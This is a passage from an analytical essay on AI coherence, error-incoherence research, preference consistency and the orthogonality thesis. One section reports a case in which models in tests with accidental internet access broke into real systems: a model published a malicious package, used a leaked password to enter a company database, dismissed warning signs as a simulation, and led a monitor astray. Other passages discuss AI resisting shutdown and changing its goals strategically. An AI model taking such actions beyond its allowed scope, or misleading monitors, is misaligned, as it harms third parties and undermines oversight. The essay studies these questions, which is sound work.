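| C | 71, 73, 71, 73 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Scales A and B are equally inaccurate, but anyone who knows that scale A reads two kilograms too high can correct for it, while nobody can predict which way scale B will err. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on each question in a set and divide the sum by the total error.

When an answer is simply right or wrong, error-incoherence can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and the program passes a test 24 times. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. Bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, provided the model fails at least once. A better model that passes 27 times out of 30 fails half as often but has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

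### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. All write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (the GPQA test) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 faults to repair in real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

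The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where the reasoning was longer or the model took more actions. Some of the safety questions were open-ended, so there was no right answer from which to measure bias. For these, they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, which also generally rose with the length of the reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

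Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

This is good evidence that length and scatter are linked, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. Perhaps a short argument can make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. When Hägele and colleagues used a setting that lets models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that length alone doesn't make errors more random.

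The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. For example, if bias² fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance fell from 0.4 to 0.2, total error would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 67%. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence on the hardest general-knowledge questions did not rise with size.

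Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The largest had five million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 32 billion in the largest Qwen3 model they tested. As model size increased, the models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. In this experiment the models always took their most likely step, so the variation came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

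Averaging several answers reduces random error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.1 and the variance of a single answer is 0.3, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 75%. Averaging 30 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 9%.

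This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument that a capable agent would repair itself. An agent that can attempt a problem many times can average out most of its random errors without understanding their causes. This method doesn't remove systematic errors, and it doesn't work for actions the agent can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues took their results to suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. But they allowed that goals developers train into a system by mistake could still cause systematic failures.

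### The survey behind the idea

The hot mess idea came from a 2023 blog post by one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He noticed that people are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet constantly undermine their own aims. He asked 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning to help him find out whether intelligence and coherence usually conflict.

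Four people together listed 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, human organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

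The survey measured people's impressions, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely. Their instructions combined several questions, including whether an entity seems to maximise a single fixed utility function and whether it avoids undermining itself. These questions can have different answers. A woman who cares about her children, her research and her garden doesn't seem to pursue one simple goal, but she may serve all three very well. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that the actions of intelligent creatures may look incoherent only because people don't understand them.

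He added that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time, because its effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. An entity with 100 units of ability that applies half of them coherently has 50 units working towards its aims, while one with 10 units that applies 90% of them coherently has only 9. So even if the survey's findings on coherence were correct, a superintelligence could still be much better than people at getting what it wanted.

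### Objections and the reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post published a few days after the research appeared, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias contributes only 0.000001 to its error, more than 99.9% of its error is random, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

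The post also pointed out that, in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The post added that the small optimisers had a large bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

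In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors well must vary her choices unpredictably, and a measure that treats all variation as error would give her a worse score for doing so. Another reader thought the finding about length was obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but this doesn't explain the coding results. Error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, so it is lower on a harder test. Across a set of tests, it can rise with difficulty only if the model's failures also become less repetitive, spreading out over tests that it sometimes passes.

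One of the researchers accepted some of the criticism, writing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what the team had studied and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He noted that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. Those two were the survey and the small optimisers. The third, which used language models, gave a mixed result, and it seems the most relevant for predicting language models.

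Sohl-Dickstein also thought that a model with a tiny, mostly random error would be good news, because any unwanted goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. This doesn't follow from the measurements, which compare separate attempts. Suppose that a model behaves well in 999 runs out of 1,000 and attacks somebody's computer in the other. Its error-incoherence on that test is 99.9%, yet it might pursue that one attack single-mindedly for hours. The first researcher to reply had acknowledged that the team didn't study whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another.

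The two sides also disagreed about deception. The critic thought that a model secretly pursuing its own goal could look friendly whenever anyone measured it. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a model would produce a consistent, unintended outcome, which the method would count as bias. The critic's point seems stronger, because the method can detect only errors that occur during a test.

Hägele and colleagues then revised both texts. They replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper and changed a heading in the blog post from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". In the revised post, they describe the finding about length as the most robust and the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. In the paper's abstract, they still predict more incoherent failures as more capable models take on harder tasks.

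Other writers thought a single number was too coarse a measure. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* attributes most of the dispute to the several meanings of "coherence", and *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

### Do their preferences fit a single ranking?

Researchers can test whether a model's preferences fit together, even though preferences have no right answers and so can't be divided into bias and variance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' preferences fit together better. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property.

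The researchers assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve around an average. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The closer a model's real choices come to such predictions, the more its preferences resemble a single ranking with some noise.

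The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Circular preferences fell to below 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random. More capable models also assigned lotteries values closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

These results support Yudkowsky's expectation that optimisation makes agents more coherent, but they mostly concern models' choices between two options. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

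One finding points towards less coherence in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. Larger models' choices better fitted a "hyperbolic" curve, which also describes many people's choices. Suppose an agent divides a sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, because the later sum is worth only 1,150/1.2 = $958 to it. But it prefers $1,150 in 14 months to $1,000 in 12 months, since these are worth $479 and $455. If it always discounts from the present, it will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change its mind when the year is up. The researchers did not test whether models reverse their choices like this, because the earlier payment was always immediate.

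Small models can also seem to lack preferences because the order of the options affects their choices more than the content does. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that a Llama model with three billion parameters always chose the first option. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a weaker bias toward the first option, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost none. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear to have no preference. Part of the increase in coherence may therefore come from larger models being less affected by the order of the options.

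Newer models give similar results on the basic test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. But experiments using these rankings showed a gap between what the models preferred and how they behaved.

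Researchers also disagree about how to explain the choices that a ranking fails to predict. Mazeika and colleagues treat them as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption and found patterns in the inconsistencies that random noise around one ranking could not explain. The patterns remained when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. If that is right, a model can follow one ranking for some groups of options and a different one for others, a little like the three directors whose majority votes formed a cycle.

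Asking language models for amounts instead of choices is a stricter test of consistency. If a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the vase for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate such amounts on a person's behalf, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this is evidence about the consistency of their estimates more than about their own preferences.

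### The same easy question, many times

People don't always repeat their answers either. In one set of data that *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used, people who were asked the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Language models did so between 54% and 99% of the time, and seven were above the human average. One of these seven, Scout, was also more likely than people to agree with opposite descriptions of itself, so it could repeat its answers even when they contradicted each other.

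Consistent answers are more useful when they are right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

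The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on a single attempt but 63% on the stricter measure.

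Some drop is expected when a model must answer correctly on every attempt. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five models did much better than this because their failures clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attributed roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every attempt, and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

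Nobody seems to have repeated Hägele and colleagues' full analysis on models from late 2026, but these results allow a rough comparison. If a model always failed on the same questions, it would fail all four attempts at a question as often as it fails a single attempt. If its failures were spread randomly across all the questions, it would fail all four attempts much less often.

| Model | One attempt fails | Four attempts all fail | Ratio |
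|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |

For 17 of the 18 models, the ratio lies between 52% and 71%, with no clear trend from the weakest to the strongest. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model, whose failures nearly all repeat. However, it fails only about a dozen questions, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys. These results show no sign that errors on short questions become more random as models improve. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding about length, since these questions take little reasoning.

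Many of the failures were also systematic across models. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. Nearly three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading an image. In about 8%, the model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, and either solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak, were among people's best subjects.

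Longer reasoning made models more reliable, but mainly on text and symbols. It doesn't help much when a model misperceives an image. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the 16-answer test from 55% to 98% for mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% for images.

### Skilled models that misjudged where they were

Extra thought can also make a model less likely to correct an error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, the model was told to find a secret on a target machine in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave the models access to the internet.

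Claude Mythos 5 spent much of its run trying to upload a malicious package to a public software library that programmers around the world use. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. This took skill and persistence, but the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. For instance, when security programs scanned its package, it took them for part of the exercise.

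Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the system was real. Researchers showed each piece of output from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

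The researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers were yes. That share later fell almost to zero, including when the model published the package. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

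These inconsistencies between contexts were biased towards carrying on with the task. This resembles myside bias in people, which Stanovich and West found to be just as common among more able students. Mythos 5's greater skill at breaking into computers did not make it weigh the evidence fairly, and its ability to explain things away may have made the error harder to correct. Its written reasoning led one of Anthropic's automatic monitors to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

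Anthropic's evidence about why the model acted as it did is less certain. Making the surroundings look more real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did, which suggests that its actions depended little on whether the surroundings were real. Yet when the researchers added a line saying explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. Anthropic also used other language models to classify most of the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them.

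Another of the four incidents involved a more random failure. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack. But when the researchers reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

Biased reasoning of this kind has generally become less common in Anthropic's newer models, with Mythos 5 as an exception. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show whether they would have recognised the real internet.

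## What partial rationality does to the orthogonality thesis

A gap in an agent's rationality, meaning a domain in which it is less than fully rational, threatens the orthogonality thesis only if the agent needs the gap to keep its goal. Even then, the gap threatens a stronger version of the thesis that Yudkowsky added later, and Bostrom's version mostly survives.

### Three claims under one name

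Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a strong form, under which an agent with an odd goal need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or have any special blindness about itself.

Suppose aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they wouldn't neglect basic needs such as eating. A superintelligence working for the same pay would do far better. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do at least as well as the paid superintelligence. That would be false if the agent had to overlook how pointless paperclips are in order to keep wanting them, whereas the paid superintelligence could notice this and keep working for the money.

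People also use "orthogonality" for a claim about likelihood, that the superintelligent agents people build may well have goals that are bad for humanity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that arguments about possibility give this claim almost no support. Knowing that a jockey could be seven feet tall, for example, hardly helps us predict the height of the next jockey. Some readers go further and take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. In the author's informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied no relationship or an extremely weak one, though some may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other.

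Most gaps in rationality don't affect any of these claims. Every physical agent has limited time and memory, so the superintelligence paid to make paperclips and the one that loves them would both make mistakes for that reason. The strong form fails only if the agent that loves paperclips needs a defect that the paid one doesn't. Even then, the possibility claim can still be true, because Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be weak in a few domains.

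How much a defect harms an agent depends on what else the agent needs the missing skill for. Arbital considers the objection that the arguments for orthogonality would also show that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible minds, and one of them presumably has that belief. But a mind that can't add will get most of its plans wrong, while a mind that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips can use the same arithmetic, physics and psychology as anyone else.

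### Does the parenthesis give the thesis away?

Bostrom's bracketed remark is open to an objection. The orthogonality thesis covers more or less any level of intelligence, which seems to include an agent that is instrumentally rational in every domain. Suppose that reasoning well about everything would lead an agent to give up the goal of making paperclips. A designer could still produce a superintelligent paperclip maximiser by leaving a gap in its reasoning. But an agent without that gap could not have the goal, so not every level of intelligence could be combined with every goal.

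The best reply is that Bostrom's main argument doesn't depend on the gap. It concerns an agent with *impeccable* instrumental rationality that lacks only some other faculty, so it covers even the highest level of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. The parenthetical remark adds another way for the thesis to be true, and its failure wouldn't weaken the main argument.

I think this reply succeeds against the moral realist, who believes that reason condemns some goals, because the reasoning that would condemn making paperclips lies outside instrumental rationality. The reply would fail if instrumental reasoning alone could lead an agent to abandon its goal, as it clearly could for a few goals. Bostrom mentions an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid. Armstrong, who writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", adds an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.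 He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called such constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his book. The post argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. They do defeat the claim that every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal. But Bostrom qualified his claim with "more or less", and none of these exceptions rules out the goal of making paperclips.

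### When good strategy changes a goal

An agent may be willing to change a much larger class of goals for purely instrumental reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could better achieve its present goal by visibly adopting a different one.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 200 paperclips alone or 1,000 with Alice's help. It promises Alice a reward that would reduce its total by 100. Once she has helped, keeping the promise would leave it with 900 paperclips instead of 1,000, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if the agent first rewrites its goal, where Alice can see it, so that keeping a promise counts for more than 100 paperclips, she helps. The agent then ends up with 900 paperclips instead of 200,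 so the rewrite serves its original goal.

This works only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its new goal. The new goal doesn't have to be kinder. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to take less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent that expects to meet enemies might even make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

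How much an agent would change its goal depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues think an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal, while one that faced a few powerful agents would probably change it somewhat. Among many equals, where any agent that fell slightly behind would die, each might sacrifice nearly all of its original goal to become better at influencing the others. The survivors could end up with almost the same goal. A more intelligent agent understands strategy better, so an agent's final goal would come to depend on its intelligence.

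Miller and colleagues use "strong orthogonality" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal in *every* environment. This differs from Yudkowsky's strong form. Their examples count against their own version, but not against the weaker claim that for more or less any such pair there is *some* environment in which the two can go together. They added the word "Strong" to their paper's title in the published version.

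The objection to Bostrom's parenthesis has some force when an agent has powerful rivals. An agent that was bad at strategy might then go on wanting only paperclips because it never saw what it could gain by changing its goal, whereas a better strategist would change it. The weaker strategist keeps its goal because its instrumental rationality is imperfect, but an agent without rivals could keep the same goal and be fully instrumentally rational.

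Even among rivals, the original goal might not disappear. A paperclip maximiser that agreed to value thumbtacks as well could later agree to hate paperclips for the sake of many more thumbtacks. To prevent this, it could include in its new goal a refusal to make any further change that would lead to fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues think the maximiser would probably do something like this, so it would probably never stop valuing paperclips altogether.

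### A blind spot and three goals

A gap in an agent's rationality can also limit which goals it pursues well, whether or not the gap protects any of them. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could play excellent chess, but he would plan poorly if his goal were to minimize his suffering over his whole life.

Suppose an agent is far better than people in every domain except understanding human moral motives, such as guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness. It makes the right choice in 99% of ordinary decisions, compared with 80% for a skilled person. When the right choice depends on moral motives, the agent is right 50% of the time and the person 85%. These figures and the shares of decisions in the second column below are illustrative.

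| Goal | Decisions that depend on moral motives | Agent's right choices | Person's right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing digits of pi | 0% | 99% | 80% |
| Running a hospital | 20% | 89% | 81% |
| Winning an election | 60% | 70% | 83% |

For the election, the agent's score is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 50% = 69.6%. It may plan its advertising very well and still promise something voters find shameful. In the hospital, it schedules operations well but misjudges whether nurses will obey an order to send dying patients home. Overall, it does better than the person as long as fewer than about 35% of decisions depend on moral motives.

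The hospital is less safe than the averages suggest, because a single order that the staff found monstrous could shut it down. The figure for pi also assumes that the agent works undisturbed on its own computer. If it took over power stations to compute more digits, people would try to stop it, and it would need to predict what they would do. But an agent that knew about its weakness could compensate for it, for example by hiring a campaign manager.

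The same abilities can therefore make an agent very competent at one goal and mediocre at another. This doesn't refute the possibility claim, which requires only that some suitable agent could exist for each goal. An agent without the gap could have the goal of winning elections. Arbital makes a similar point about designs that can't have certain goals at all. AIXItl, for instance, can have goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, but would need major changes before it could have the goal of creating diamonds.

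To rule out a goal altogether, the gap would have to be one that the agent couldn't close without losing the goal. An optimist about superintelligence could argue for this as follows:

1. There are moral truths, and anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them.
2. Nobody can predict people well without grasping these truths, because they influence what people do.
3. An agent that wants to turn everyone into paperclips has to predict people well, because they will resist.

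If all three premises were true, a morally blind agent would fail to carry out a harmful plan, and a morally perceptive one would abandon it. Highly intelligent agents would then hardly ever have goals that harmed people.

The second premise looks weakest to me, because an agent can predict a strike from what nurses *believe* is wrong. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the possibility that modelling social behaviour requires some real sense of social responsibility. That would help the optimist, but the post doesn't present it as a finding. The third premise also has exceptions. People can't resist a plan they notice too late, and a powerful enough agent could ignore their resistance.

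### Goals that shift as reasoning improves

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis assumes that an agent can get better at reasoning while its goal stays the same. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) doubts that minds divide neatly into a part that reasons and a part that holds goals.

One of Taylor's arguments is that less intelligent agents will tend to have incoherent preferences, because maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation in a complicated world, while the threat of money pumps pushes more intelligent agents towards coherence. If so, incoherent preferences are awkward to combine with great intelligence, and may limit how intelligent an agent can become. This would contradict the strong form and cast some doubt on the possibility claim.

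The argument depends on the claim that avoiding losses requires coherence, and Thornley and Bales found major gaps in the case for that claim. The argument also concerns preferences that few people would call a goal. When a reader of the Arbital article asked whether a very powerful agent could have circular preferences, the reply was that nothing important depends on the answer. The thesis could exclude such agents and still cover both friendly agents and paperclip maximisers.

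Taylor's argument about changing beliefs seems stronger. An agent has to express its goal in terms of things it believes exist, and those beliefs change as it learns. For example, an agent might want to produce as much phlogiston as possible, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. It can work hard at this only until it learns enough chemistry to know that phlogiston doesn't exist. Then it must either reinterpret its goal or go on wanting something it knows it can't have. So a gap in an agent's knowledge of one domain can preserve a goal. Taylor thinks that even paperclips become a less natural thing to want as an agent's understanding of physics improves, but people could still identify paperclips after learning about atoms.

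An extra defect could falsify the strong form but make little practical difference. In the discussion beneath the Arbital article, Yudkowsky asked whether orthogonality would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had understood the thesis to require that the difference shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the agent only had to be half as efficient.

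Christiano also estimated how much a 5% handicap would matter. Suppose two projects compete to take over the world and the more productive one wins. If each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap would matter more over a long contest, because luck would even out. Christiano thought human values were more likely than paperclips to carry such a handicap, so he regarded most plausible failures of orthogonality as bad news.

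### Agents that people could build

Armstrong defends orthogonality for agents that people could actually build. He thinks his arguments make it more likely that people could build highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal, but he admits they don't prove it. He therefore sets out to prove a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of agents people could build.

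Armstrong begins with human-level AI. People have had very different goals, and his examples include religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people can build a human-level AI, they can probably give it a goal that some person has had. They can also go beyond the goals people have had. Someone with a gun to his head will use all his intelligence to pursue a goal he cares nothing about. A designer could build a similar threat into a single system by combining an AI that fears deletion with a simple program that deletes it unless the number of paperclips keeps rising. The system as a whole would then pursue paperclips.

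Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence involves an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI that wants paperclips and is connected to an oracle could list possible actions, ask how many paperclips each would produce, and pick the best. Together, the two AIs would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who denies that people could build such a maximiser must therefore deny that people could build an oracle.

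This argument is weaker but still works if the oracle's understanding has gaps. Someone who relied on an oracle that misunderstood voters would lose elections, unless the human-level AI knew enough about people to correct the oracle's mistakes. The argument is also a problem for people who think that grasping moral truths would change an agent's goals, because they have to say that an oracle which understood people perfectly would refuse to help, or that nobody could build it.

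Armstrong describes two ways he might be wrong. The first, which he calls convergence, is that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. He finds this very unlikely, because designers who suspected it would do all they could to prevent it. The second, incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. He admits that his arguments against this are weaker.

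A reader of Armstrong's earlier draft suggested a way that agents might still converge on the same goal. An agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Paperclip maximisers would then have to be bad at philosophy, which would limit their intelligence. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough to call this likely, and that he was trying to show only that convergence was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader still thought it more likely than that. Neither had much evidence, since humans are the only philosophers anyone has been able to study.

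Even if people could build an agent with almost any goal, they might be much more likely to choose some goals than others. Armstrong expected the orthogonality thesis to matter less as people learned how AI would be made. He wrote that by the eve of the first superintelligence, it would have "pretty much collapsed" into a forecast about particular designs, including their designers' likely mistakes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that most developers want AI that suits people, which could produce a strong link between intelligence and acceptable goals even if no law of nature required one.

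*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. The maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changes, and its rivals don't have to do this. One reader answered that ants have done extremely well without much intelligence. The author concedes a more serious difficulty, that a maximiser might win once and then prevent any rival from appearing. Nobody has measured how much of a disadvantage it is to keep a simple goal. If the disadvantage were around 5%, Christiano's estimate suggests that the maximiser would have a good chance in one decisive contest and a poor one in a long series.

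### Which claims survive

The damage depends on how the shortfall is connected with the agent's goal:

| Shortfall | Such an agent is possible | It needs no extra defect | People are likely to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time and memory | Survives | Survives | Unaffected |
| A gap that makes the agent bad at pursuing its goal | Survives, since another agent could lack the gap | Survives | Less likely, if developers notice the failures |
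| Blindness to moral truths, which the agent needs to keep its goal | Survives at every level of intelligence in Bostrom's sense | Fails | Depends on whether the blindness weakens other abilities |
| A gap in instrumental rationality, which the agent needs to keep its goal | Survives for a superintelligence, but not for an agent without gaps | Fails | Less likely, if training or rivals remove the gap |

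The phlogiston goal belongs in the last row if having a goal means actively pursuing it. The paperclip goal belongs there only when the agent has rivals strong enough to make changing its goal worthwhile. It belongs in the row above if the moral realist is right that an agent that understood what matters would stop wanting paperclips.

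## Predicting an agent that is only partly rational

People often predict what someone will do by working out what would be sensible. This method fails wherever the person isn't sensible, so a gap in a superintelligence's rationality that people don't know about makes every forecast of its behavior less reliable. If people understand the gap, they may be able to forecast particular mistakes.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

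Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want and do:

- Design: if the designers manage to give the agent the goal they intended, it will pursue that goal. People can predict this even before the agent exists, provided they know who will build it and what the builders want.
- Inheritance: a digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after improvements make it superintelligent. The copying or the improvements could also corrupt those motives.
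- Convergent instrumental reasons: people who know almost nothing about an agent's goals can still expect it to seek whatever helps with most goals, such as survival and resources.

Gaps in an agent's rationality do limited harm to predictions based on its design. If people know that an agent's goal is to run a hospital, they can still predict that it will try, but not that it will run the hospital well. The gaps might even be easier to foresee in an agent copied from a human brain, because it would probably inherit human biases, which psychologists have studied for decades.

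Predictions from convergent reasons are the most vulnerable to imperfect rationality, because they rely on the agent's rationality instead of on information about its goals. They work only if the agent recognises its reasons, as Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to do, and then acts on them. Bostrom mentions that people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to complete their tax returns, whatever else they want. Yet every year some people put off the form until it is too late, even though they know they will be fined. An agent that understood human motives badly might not recognise its reasons at all. It wouldn't realise that people were about to switch it off, for example, so it would do nothing to stop them.

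Even a perfectly rational agent would sometimes ignore a convergent reason. Agents usually have reason to preserve their final goals, but Bostrom points out that storing a complicated goal takes memory. If an agent has detailed wishes about a situation that will almost certainly never arise, it may do better to delete them and use the memory for something else. People would need to know the agent's circumstances as well as its general reasons to predict this.

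### Predicting the result without the moves

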